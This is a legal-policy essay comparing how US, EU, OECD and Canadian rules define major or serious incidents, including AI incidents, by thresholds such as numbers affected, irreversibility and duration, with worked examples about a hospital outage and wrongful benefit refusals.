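Federal agencies must use almost the same wording to classify their own security incidents. A 2014 law on federal information security requires an agency to notify Congress of a "major incident" and leaves the definition to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's current definition, in *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025), repeats the directive's list of harms and adds a threshold. An agency must classify a breach as major if someone without authorization gains access to, copies out, alters or deletes the personal data of 100,000 or more people. A smaller breach can still qualify because of the harm it is likely to do. Fiscal year 2025 is over, but the White House's list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement as of June 24, 2026.

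The guidance also ties the definition to a severity scale that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses to score incidents, with major incidents at Level 3 or above. Level 3 requires a likely "demonstrable" impact and Level 4 a likely "significant" one, while Level 5 means an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives. Level 3 covers impacts on public confidence but Level 4 does not, so a breach that damages only public trust can be a major incident but can't be rated above Level 3. This seems a sensible way to treat a harm that is real but hard to measure.

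The agency itself decides whether an incident is major. Its chief information officer, its chief information security officer and the managers of the affected system take part, along with its senior privacy official if the incident is a breach. They may consult CISA and the budget office, and must tell both within one hour of deciding that an incident is major. The agency must notify Congress and its inspector general within seven days of having a reasonable basis for that conclusion. For a major breach, it must also estimate the number of people affected in a further report, due 30 days after discovery. Every major incident also counts as a significant cyber incident under the directive, so it may lead to a coordination group.

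The one-hour deadline is less strict than it sounds, because the hour starts when the agency decides that an incident is major, not when it discovers the incident. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes an intrusion into networks that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps. An inquiry into abnormal activity began on February 17, 2026. According to CPO Magazine, the FBI determined that the breach was a major incident on March 23, 34 days later. It may have told CISA about the intrusion well before then, since an agency must report even an unexplained event after 72 hours of investigation. But the deadlines that depend on severity may not have started until March 23.

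### Why loose terms cause little trouble here

One possible reason these definitions work is that no one is punished under them. If officials wrongly call an attack significant or a breach major, the result is unnecessary meetings for some of them or an unnecessary letter to Congress. Officials can therefore apply the definitions in doubtful cases without a company being penalized for their mistake.

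The 100,000-person rule shows that this explanation is incomplete. Agencies are not fined for major incidents, but an agency that declares one must explain its security failures to several congressional committees, so it has a motive to decide that the harm was not "demonstrable". The rule removes that choice for large breaches, which is useful because the agency has a conflict of interest whether or not there is a penalty.

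Congress has also attached prison sentences to equally open-ended phrases. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, damaging a computer can become a felony if it causes "a threat to public health or safety". Other qualifying harms include $5,000 in losses or damage to ten computers within a year. But the defendant must have deliberately broken into a computer or sent damaging code. The phrase then affects how serious the crime is, and the defendant already had fair warning that the conduct was wrong.

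Vague terms cause more trouble when a duty falls on companies that have done nothing wrong. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but left CISA to define which incidents count. According to ExecutiveGov, industry groups raised concerns about the scope of the rule that CISA proposed in 2024, and the administration delayed the rule until May 2026. The reporting deadline therefore could not take effect until more than four years after the law passed.

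The Federal Communications Commission measures damage to telephone service, an essential function, in user-minutes, meaning the number of users multiplied by the minutes without service. It has long required telephone companies to report outages that last at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes. A 30-minute outage reaches that threshold at 30,000 users, and a two-hour outage at 7,500. A company can estimate both the number of users and the duration from its own records while the lines are still down. A similar formula would be harder to write for hospitals, because losing an emergency room for an hour is very different from losing a billing system for an hour.

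### A procurement bill that counts refused benefits

The *PREPARED for AI Act* (S. 4495), a U.S. Senate bill, dealt with AI that federal agencies buy or use. Senators Gary Peters (D-Michigan) and Thom Tillis (R-North Carolina) introduced it in June 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The bill as introduced defined an "adverse incident" as any incident or malfunction of AI that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of nine results.

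Several of the nine concern harm to people, property or the environment, including a death, damage to a person's health, and material damage to property or the environment. Others concern institutions: the loss of a mission-critical system, the failure of an agency's mission, and "material or irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Because of the "or", a temporary disruption would count if it was material. The European Union's AI Act joins similar words with "and", so a disruption would have to meet both conditions.

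Two more results listed in S. 4495 are the denial of a job, contract or grant that the person would otherwise have received, and the denial of a benefit or payment to someone who would have been eligible. If a federal agency had made the two million wrongful refusals in the welfare case, the bill would have explicitly covered them, from the first refusal onward. It would also have let the director of the budget office add new kinds of result after giving public notice.

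Because a single refusal was enough to count as an adverse incident, the definition did not distinguish catastrophes from clerical errors. An agency that handled a million applications a year and wrongly refused 1 percent of them because of its AI system would have had 10,000 adverse incidents. The duties that followed from an incident were light enough to make that tolerable. If the agency or its supplier learned of an incident, it had to report it "promptly" to the other, and the supplier had to act immediately to fix any incident the agency reported. The agency's head could waive those steps for a particular incident by giving written reasons. The budget office was to write the reporting procedures, which could perhaps have let agencies report similar errors in batches.

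Elsewhere, the bill treated the number of people affected as a factor to be weighed. Each agency had to sort its uses of AI into risk classes, taking account of "scale", meaning the seriousness and probability of the harm, and "scope", which included the number of people affected. Both terms also appear in the UN Guiding Principles. The bill left out the Principles' third measure, irremediable character, and added "optionality", the degree to which people can choose whether the AI affects them. Optionality would count heavily against the welfare agency's system, because claimants can't apply to another agency instead.

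### What "critical infrastructure" covers

S. 4495 identified critical infrastructure partly by sector, using a presidential list of 16 sectors, including energy, financial services and health care, and adding the systems that run elections. S. 2938 and the 2022 disaster law use an older definition, from a 2001 statute, based on the consequences of losing a system or asset. That definition, in section 5195c(e) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital to the United States that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

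The words "debilitating impact" describe the importance of an asset, not the severity of an incident. A system meets the test if losing it completely would have a debilitating impact on the country. A national payment network meets it, so even a ten-minute failure is a disruption of critical infrastructure. A law that covers any "disruption of critical infrastructure" therefore needs another word or number to specify how severe the disruption must be.

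The test can also exclude services that people urgently need. Health care is one of the 16 sectors, but the loss of a single rural clinic would not debilitate the United States, even if the next clinic were 90 miles away. The 2001 definition contains no list that would settle whether to judge the clinic alone or as part of a national system, so a court would have to decide.

### A liability bill with no number for infrastructure

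In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning that they would have to pay for it even if they had been careful. Any of four results would count as catastrophic:

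- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage;
- "significant disruption of critical infrastructure".

The bill has no list of conduct like California's, so a careless mistake by a model would count in the same way as help with a weapon.

Deaths and injuries across all of one developer's models count either in a single event or as a total over any twelve-month period, starting on any date. Nine deaths a month in unrelated accidents would total 108 in a year and make the developer liable, while eight a month would total 96 and would not. The twelve-month total would therefore cover cumulative harm that the single-incident condition excludes, including some standing conditions that kill or injure people or damage property.

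A developer with more users reaches a fixed total more easily. A company whose models have 100 million users would reach it at one death a year per million users, while a company with one million users would have to be a hundred times as dangerous per user. That may be fair, since the larger company causes more harm in total and earns more. But the bill doesn't subtract lives saved, so a widely used medical model could meet the definition while reducing deaths overall.

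Aggregation also creates a timing problem for victims. A family that sues after the fortieth death can't yet show that a catastrophic harm has occurred. If 60 more people die within the twelve months, the family's claim becomes valid. The bill allows six years from the discovery of an injury, which should usually be long enough to learn whether the threshold has been met. Proving that a model caused each of 100 separate deaths will be harder, since strict liability removes the need to prove fault but not causation.

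The infrastructure clause sets no numerical threshold. It uses the 2001 definition and adds any "model or asset" whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety. "Model" is probably a mistake for "system", the word in the federal definition, but read literally it could cover the failure of an AI model on which the state depends. The addition lowers the test from national to state importance, so a benefits office that serves two million people might qualify. As with the other laws, it is unclear whether wrong decisions by an office that stayed open would count as a "disruption".

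Only the word "significant" therefore separates a catastrophe from an ordinary outage, and the bill sets no threshold for duration, number of customers affected or amount of loss. It also leaves unclear whether several small outages can be counted together. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, describes all four harms as measured per event or over any twelve months, but the bill's text gives no period for infrastructure.

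This vagueness matters less for compensation than it might seem. Common-law strict liability for dangerous activities such as blasting has no minimum level of harm, so a company that cracks one neighbor's wall must pay for it. The thresholds in the ARCH Act narrow that rule to large events. Compensation is also limited to the loss victims can prove, so if a court wrongly called a brief outage significant, the developer would in principle owe only for the losses that outage caused. The institute argues that victims need strict liability because the evidence of a developer's carelessness is inside the developer's laboratories.

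The civil penalties have no such link to the loss. A state's attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, but the bill removes that cap for harm to infrastructure, and it lists no factors for a court to use in setting the amount. The least precisely defined of the four harms thus carries the largest possible penalty. Taking care is no defense, and a developer couldn't tell in advance which outages would expose it to a penalty. California's law also penalizes developers, but only for failures they can avoid, such as not filing a report.

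The word "significant" also affects which models the bill covers. To count as a frontier model, a model must be able to cause harm "of a character and magnitude" that the bill calls catastrophic. If a 40-minute outage at one utility is significant, that condition excludes very few capable models, and the computing threshold for developers becomes the main limit on the bill's coverage.

A state could keep the infrastructure clause and fix most of these problems. It could define "significant" separately for each sector, using user-minutes for telephones and similar measures for electricity and payments, and keep the open wording for services that nobody yet knows how to measure. It could also restore the cap on penalties except where the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway. Unlimited penalties would then require proof of fault, but victims could still recover their losses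 without it.

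## The EU test of serious and irreversible disruption

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in June 2024, a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to fall under the Act's shortest reporting deadline, which is two days.

The duty to report falls on providers, the companies that develop an AI system and supply it under their own name. The duty covers only "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or checking eligibility for public benefits, and others because they are safety parts of regulated products such as lifts. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator in the country where the incident happened.

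### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of several listed harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, explains how providers should interpret each harm. The reporting deadlines are in the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the Act as it stood in July 2026. They are maximum periods, counted from the day the provider or, in some cases, the organization using the system becomes aware of the incident.

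| Harm | How severe it must be | Must it be permanent? | Report due within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | One death | – | 10 days |
| Harm to health | Serious | No, a temporary impairment can count | 15 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible | Yes | 2 days |
| Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Significant and on a large scale, according to the draft | No | 15 days, or 2 if "widespread" |
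| Harm to property or the environment | Serious | No, but permanence helps to make it serious | 15 days |

Permanence therefore has a different role in different parts of the definition. For property, it is one of five factors to weigh under the draft, along with others such as repair costs and the effect on people's livelihoods. For the environment, reversibility is one of four factors that the draft takes from an EU directive on environmental crime. For health, permanence hardly matters, and a patient who recovers fully may still have suffered serious harm. Only the infrastructure clause excludes a harm because somebody repaired it. If an AI fault shut down a city's traffic control for three weeks and engineers then fully restored it, the shutdown would fall outside that clause. The provider would have to report it only if it had also caused one of the other harms.

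### How the Commission reads "irreversible"

The Act takes its broad definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 directive. The definition includes any asset, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for providing an essential service. It has no equivalent of the "debilitating impact" test in the 2001 US definition, so the words "serious" and "irreversible" are the main limits on what the EU test covers.

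The word "serious" narrows the test very little. The draft's examples include an imminent threat to life and the destruction of key infrastructure, but also "disruption in social and economic activities", which describes almost any outage. A footnote adds that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm.

To judge whether a disruption is irreversible, the draft tells providers to consider whether it involves:

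- rebuilding physical works, or replacing specialized equipment that is hard to obtain;
- pollution of water, soil or air;
- the destruction or corruption of vital records, for instance patient files or civil registries, that nobody can reliably recover;
- the permanent loss of a critical node, such as a rail junction or power substation, that would take years to repair or replace;
- the loss of a satellite whose replacement typically takes years.

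An operator can eventually rebuild a substation or launch another satellite, so the Commission is using "irreversible" to mean something closer to "very slow to reverse". This seems sensible, because a literal reading would leave little except lost data. But the draft gives a timescale of years only for nodes and satellites, and none for rebuilding or contamination. The loss of a pumping station might therefore qualify even if builders replaced it in six weeks, while a software failure that stopped the pumps for four months might not, if engineers eventually got everything running again. Overdosing a reservoir with chlorine would also count as contamination, even if the water company flushed it out the next day. Since the draft presents these as aspects to take into account, none is decisive alone, and a regulator could dismiss the chlorine case.

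The draft's list also doesn't match the wording of the Act. Article 3(49) requires an irreversible disruption of the "management or operation" of infrastructure, but most of the list concerns physical damage, which can outlast the disruption. If a fire destroys a substation, the damage will last for years even if the grid company ends the disruption within an hour by rerouting the power.

### Two failures at a hospital

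Suppose an AI system that sorts emergency patients by urgency, a use the Act lists as high-risk, malfunctions and brings down a hospital group's network. Staff work on paper, cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere. After five days, technicians have restored every system and record. The disruption was serious because it put patients at risk, but it was not irreversible, so the infrastructure clause does not cover it.

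Now suppose the network is back after one day, but the malfunction has corrupted the patient records and their backups, so that details of allergies, old scans and test results are permanently lost. This matches the draft's example of patient data almost exactly, and the provider would have two days to report, even though the outage was four days shorter. A provider could object that the hospitals were operating again on the second day, so only the loss of data was irreversible. That objection is probably wrong, because a hospital without its patients' histories is not operating as it did before, but a court would have to decide the point.

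The five-day outage may still be reportable because of harm to patients. If someone died because a doctor couldn't see a test result, the provider would have 10 days to report. If a delay made a patient ill enough to need a longer hospital stay, that would count as serious harm to health, and the provider would have 15 days. At least one of these is quite likely in a real outage of this length. But the provider would need to trace the harm to a particular patient, whereas the outage itself was obvious on the first morning.

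If nobody was hurt, some regulators would still hear of the outage. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption of services, even if the disruption can be reversed. Organizations covered by the directive, which can include hospitals, must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. But because of the irreversibility condition, the AI regulator does not get a report from the company that knows the system best. That company also has no duty under Article 73 to investigate and correct the fault, even though the same software may be running in 40 other hospitals. The Commission describes the Article 73 reporting duty as an early warning system, so it is hard to justify leaving out failures that caused no lasting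 harm.

The Act could have given providers 15 days to report a serious disruption that engineers repaired, as it does for serious damage to property. The argument for the irreversibility condition is that a two-day deadline is demanding and regulators would otherwise receive too many reports of ordinary outages. That is a good reason to reserve the two-day deadline for permanent damage, but it doesn't justify exempting repaired disruptions from reporting.

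### Judging permanence in two days

A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption, even though it may take weeks to establish that the disruption is permanent. It has ten days to report a death, which is usually certain at once. Some permanent damage can be confirmed quickly. If a transformer has burned out, the manufacturer can say whether a new one will take three weeks or three years. Permanent data loss is harder to confirm. Suppose that the hospitals' network fails on a Monday and the provider learns of it the same day. By Wednesday the technicians know that backups exist, but they need another week to find out whether the backups are intact.

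Under the European Commission's draft, if it isn't clear by the deadline whether the disruption is irreversible, the provider should submit an incomplete initial report and complete it later. Article 73(5) already permits incomplete reports, but the Commission would expect one whenever irreversibility is in doubt.

On the second day of a major outage, few providers can rule out permanent damage, so nearly all of them would have to report. The irreversibility condition would then mainly exclude outages that engineers have already repaired, or are sure they can repair, before the deadline. In the five-day hospital outage, the provider would report on Wednesday and add by the weekend that everything had been recovered. The regulator would hear about a disruption that turned out not to be a serious incident, which is arguably a better result than the definition itself produces.

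The legal weakness is that under Article 73(3), the two days run from awareness of a serious incident "as defined in" the infrastructure clause, and that definition includes irreversibility. A provider that discovered the ruined backups on the ninth day could argue that the two days started then, and that it had until the eleventh day to report. The rule for deaths supports this argument, because Article 73(4) requires a report as soon as the provider suspects that its system was the cause, while the infrastructure rule does not mention suspicion. Commission guidance cannot override the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means. Still, the provider's reading would reward slow investigation. American rules have the same problem, as the FBI took 34 days to classify its wiretap breach.

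The national regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an early report, and must notify the Commission of any serious incident immediately. The provider has to investigate without delay, and must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The draft's list of possible alterations includes software updates, hardware replacements and changed log files. Technicians also make these changes when they are trying to get a hospital running. The provider doesn't have to wait for permission, but it has one more message to send during the first two days. The draft doesn't explain how a regulator should treat a first report once the disruption proves reversible, though presumably the regulator would close the file.

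The provider also depends on its customers for the facts, because the hospitals that use the triage software hold the records and backups. Under the draft, an organization that uses a high-risk system should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the customer takes over the provider's duties. A hospital would then have to judge whether the disruption is irreversible and what part the AI system played in it, while running its wards with paper records.

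The test in the Act could be whether the operator expects to restore the service and its records within, say, 30 days. That would be easier to answer than whether the disruption is irreversible, since engineers already make such estimates in the first hours of an outage. A provider could also revise the estimate without having been wrong about the law.

### "On a large scale"

The number of people affected matters under the EU rules' clause on fundamental rights. Under the Commission's draft, only infringements that significantly interfere with rights protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and do so on a large scale, should be reportable. The Act itself covers any "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" and, unlike the clauses on health, infrastructure and property, does not require it to be serious. Read literally, this would make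 one unlawful rejection of one job applicant a serious incident. The Commission reasons that without the narrower reading, regulators would receive reports that call for no action.

The draft gives no number for "large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. All three are patterns rather than single mistakes, but a pattern can affect few people or many. A recruitment system could exclude every woman from a pool of 30 applicants or 300,000. EU data protection law also uses "large scale" without a figure, and under the regulators' guidelines the number of people matters both in absolute terms and as a share of the relevant population. Under a proportional test, excluding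 every woman from the pool of 30 might count as large scale. EU rules on financial incidents do set figures for the number of clients affected.

A provider often can't tell from its own records how many people its system has harmed. A rejected applicant can't know that the system rejects women generally, and each employer sees only its own applicants, so someone has to combine the figures. The two-day problem doesn't arise here, but the 15-day reporting period begins only when the provider or the employer becomes aware of the incident, and a provider that never combines the figures may never become aware of it.

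The two million wrongful refusals in the welfare case are harm on a large scale, and a system that checks eligibility for public benefits is high-risk. It is uncertain whether the agency or the provider infringed an obligation under *EU* law, because national law governs most benefits and the Charter binds a country only when it is implementing EU law. If the model had refused mainly claimants from one ethnic group, the case for an infringement would be much stronger. A misreading that affected all claimants equally might fall under data protection rules on accuracy or automated decisions, but a provider could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report. The infrastructure clause does not apply, because the agency resumed the payments and paid what it owed.

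### Counting countries instead of people

The Act also shortens the deadline for infringements that affect several member states. A provider has two days instead of 15 to report a "widespread infringement". Article 3(61) defines this as an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests in one of two patterns. In the first, the people affected live in at least two member states other than the one where the conduct took place or where the company responsible is based. In the second, the same operator commits infringements with common features in at least three member states at the same time. The Act puts neither "and" nor "or" between the patterns. A nearly identical definition in a 2017 EU regulation on consumer protection uses "or", which is the natural reading here too.

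A provider can usually count the affected countries quickly from its customer list, but that count is a poor measure of how many people an infringement reaches. Germany has more than 80 million inhabitants, while Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta together have a little over two million. If a system discriminated against five million people in Germany alone, and its provider was also based there, the provider would have the 15-day deadline. If a system discriminated against a few thousand people spread over the three small countries, its provider could have the two-day deadline, as long as a regulator accepted a few thousand as a large scale.

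The rule makes more sense as a way to find incidents that several national regulators will have to handle together. The consumer regulation has a further category for infringements in at least two-thirds of member states that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. The AI Act leaves that category out.

Article 73(3) mentions a widespread infringement "or" a serious incident affecting infrastructure, which suggests that a widespread infringement is reportable even if it is not a serious incident. Under the draft's reading, which is again narrower, the infringement must also be a serious incident. An infringement in three countries that was too small to be "large scale" would therefore not be reportable. The number of countries affects only how fast the provider must report an incident that is already reportable.

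### Exemptions for sectors with their own rules

The Act limits what some providers must report so that they do not report the same event twice, which may remove much of what the infrastructure clause covers. Under Article 73(9), a provider of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses reports only infringements of fundamental rights if it is already subject to equivalent EU reporting duties. Article 73(10) applies the same limit to medical devices.

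The draft concludes that AI safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity fall under this exemption, because NIS2 and the directive on critical entities cover those sectors. But Article 73(9) refers to the duties of the *provider*. A power company must report a blackout under those directives, while the software firm that sold it an AI system for balancing the grid may have no such duty. On the draft's reading, neither would have to report the blackout under the AI Act's infrastructure clause, even if the damage was permanent. The firm would have to report only in cases such as its system cutting off poor neighborhoods first, which is close to one of the draft's examples.

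This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage of the same draft, in which the European Commission advises providers that a severe disruption they or their customers have reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. The two passages cannot both apply fully to a grid-balancing system. The Commission seems to have known that this part needed work, because in its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it specifically asked for feedback and examples on how the duty fits with other reporting regimes. The consultation ran until November 7, 2025.

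The hospital example also depends on an exemption for medical devices, which may legally include software that sorts patients by urgency. If the software is a medical device, the provider would not have to report even the permanent loss of records as a disruption of infrastructure. It might instead have to report the loss within 15 days as an infringement of fundamental rights, since the Charter protects personal data and EU law requires hospitals to keep it secure.

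### The OECD's definitions and the code for general-purpose models

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, also uses the words "serious and irreversible disruption" in its 2024 definitions of AI incidents. Its "serious AI incident" closely resembles the EU's serious incident, and both require disruption to infrastructure to be serious and irreversible. However, the OECD's definition itself counts only serious violations of human rights, a limit that the Commission adds to the EU's definition through guidance. The OECD's definition also covers serious harm to "communities", a word that does not appear in the AI Act.

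The OECD also has a lower category, the ordinary "AI incident", which includes any disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not it is serious or permanent. Researchers could therefore still record and count the five-day hospital outage as an incident. The AI Act does not require ordinary incidents to be reported, so its reporting system omits outages that are not both serious and irreversible.

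The most severe category on the OECD's scale is the "AI disaster", a serious AI incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. Much like the 2022 US law on global catastrophic risk, this definition measures harm to essential functions against the capacity to respond. The disruption doesn't have to be permanent. A two-week blackout could exceed a region's capacity to cope even if every customer is reconnected at the end. It would qualify as a serious incident, as the definition requires, if it caused deaths or serious harm to a community. The OECD can use such open wording because none of its definitions creates a legal duty.

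Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The deadlines are in Measure 9.3 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance. The code sets the same two-day limit for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm.

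Under the code, the two days begin when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. That is fairer to a company several steps removed from the hospital, though it doesn't make it any easier to judge whether the disruption is permanent. Developers update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution, so they can report later findings, such as whether the backups were ruined. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which determines the risks these developers must manage beforehand, refers to a model's reach instead of irreversibility.

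### When the duty takes effect

Article 73 required the Commission to issue its guidance by August 2, 2025. The draft appeared almost eight weeks after that deadline, with several examples still blank. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026, when most of the Act was due to take effect. But Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which it updated after the Act was amended in July 2026. The Commission could therefore still change how it interprets "irreversible" and "large scale".

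The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, also complicated the starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the Act's rules on classifying high-risk systems, and the main duties of their providers, until December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and until August 2, 2028, for regulated products. The amendments did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter.

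Sources disagree about when the duty to report serious incidents takes effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats it as in force since August 2, 2026, for AI in certain regulated products, while Latvijas Banka gives dates in 2027 and 2028. The Commission's reasoning supports the later dates. In a presentation reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so duties elsewhere in the Act may formally be in force but bind nobody. The Commission was discussing the proposal and used a different article as its example, but the same reasoning applies to Article 73. On that view, no provider yet has to report a serious incident.

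The amendments also affect who will decide whether a provider should have reported. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, though infrastructure systems stay with national regulators. The AI Office will be able to fine such companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. With fines of that size, a company will want to know what "large scale" means before deciding not to report. For other providers, each member state sets the penalties.

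The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same. A welfare agency that bought its eligibility software in 2026 and never redesigned it could therefore remain outside the reporting duty until then.

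## Canada's scale of harm by reversibility and duration

The EU test classifies a disruption as either irreversible or not, while Canada's federal government rates permanence on a four-level scale. Canadian departments do this rating before a system goes into use. The scale is based on the assumption that irreversible harm calls for more caution than reversible harm of the same size. That assumption needs justification, because a damage estimate counts a lost dollar the same whether or not it can be recovered.

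### Why permanence counts apart from size

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave one defense of grading harm by reversibility in a 1974 paper about developing land that nobody could later return to wilderness. They showed that when better information may arrive later, an irreversible choice has a disadvantage that is easy to miss, because whoever makes it can no longer act on that information. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

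Suppose an agency is considering an AI system that yields a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 20 if it is not. The chance that it is safe is 0.7.

| The agency's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy with no way back | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Deploy, and withdraw at a loss of 2 if the system proves unsafe | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 | 6.4 |
| Pay 1 to wait for the answer, then deploy only if safe | 0.7 × 10 − 1 | 6 |

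The system is equally likely to be unsafe in every row. Being able to withdraw it is worth 5.4 to an agency that would otherwise have to commit permanently, but only 0.4 to an agency that could wait, because waiting is already worth 6.

The result depends on how hard withdrawal is. If withdrawing causes a loss of 3, deploying with the option to withdraw is worth 6.1 and beats waiting. If the loss is 4, it is worth 5.8 and no longer beats waiting. The agency also has to notice the problem in time. If the damage reaches 12 before anyone sees it, deployment is worth only 3.4, even if the off switch works instantly. Waiting also has a weakness, since some dangers appear only when real people use a system.

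Option value disappears once there is nothing left to learn, but permanence can still matter because money cannot replace some losses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats this idea as separate from option value. An insurer can pay for a new warehouse, but no payment can bring back an extinct species or the years a child spent in the wrong foster home. That would be true even if everyone had known the outcome from the start.

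Sunstein takes seriously the objection that every choice is irreversible in some respect. Even an afternoon spent on a form cannot be recovered. Caution can also do permanent harm, as when a patient misses treatment while a hospital waits for a safer diagnostic tool. The option-value calculation can count such losses against waiting. If the loss from waiting were more than 6 instead of 1, deployment would be better even if it could not be reversed. The objection is a more serious problem for legal drafting, because a law that refers to "irreversible harm" without specifying what someone must be able to restore, and how fully, could apply to almost anything.

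### Four levels of impact

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, binds federal departments, not AI companies. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government administration. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients, such as whether to pay someone a benefit, or that help officials make them. Before such a system goes into use, the senior official responsible for the programme must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels.

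The level descriptions and duties below come from the directive as amended in 2023. The score bands come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated May 2026.

| Level | Score | Impacts will often be | Outside review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to none | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | System may decide | None |
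| II, moderate | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | One expert | System may decide | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | One expert | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | Two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

A department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of getting the expert review. From Level II upward, it also had to tell clients that a system was involved, examine the effects on different groups of people, and plan for the system being unavailable. If a department ignores the directive, the Treasury Board can impose whatever penalty it considers appropriate under Canada's financial administration law.

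The descriptions pair reversibility with duration, but a reversible harm can last for years, as when an appeal restores a pension after three years. A week in detention is brief but irreversible. The word "often" in the descriptions allows for such cases, so an irreversible effect does not by itself prove that a department chose the wrong level.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has revised the directive since 2023. Its draft of the revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the progression from brief to perpetual impacts but also described each level partly by its context and data. The draft proposed more duties at the lowest level, so that even a Level I system would need notice to clients, an assistant deputy minister's approval, and staff who could override its decisions. It also dropped the option of publishing in a journal instead of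 consulting an expert.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which relies on the directive's 2023 wording, says that a human must still make the final decision at the two highest levels. It adds that departments using AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, need a way to apply the directive's conditions to them. If an agent has gathered the evidence, dismissed half of it and written the refusal letter, an officer's signature is a weak safeguard against a decision that is hard to reverse.

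### From answers to a score

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A department adds up a system's points and converts the total to a percentage of that maximum. A system with 50 points scores 30 percent and falls in Level II, while one with 90 points scores 53 percent and falls in Level III.

Departments can then lower their risk score through another 41 questions, worth 77 points, about how they manage the risks, for example through consultations, audit trails and a way for clients to challenge decisions. A department that earns at least 80 percent of those points (62 or more) may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. The system with 90 points would drop to 76.5, or 45 percent. If the reduced score sets the level, the system moves to Level II, where no human has to make the final decision. Some deduction for an appeals process is reasonable, because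 appeals make a wrong decision easier to undo, but consulting the communications staff can help to earn the same deduction without having that effect.

Only two questions in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool directly concern permanence. As worded in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), one is whether the impacts of the decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. The other is how long they could last, with answers from "brief" through months and years to "perpetual". The department must explain its answers, including any measures that would reduce the risk.

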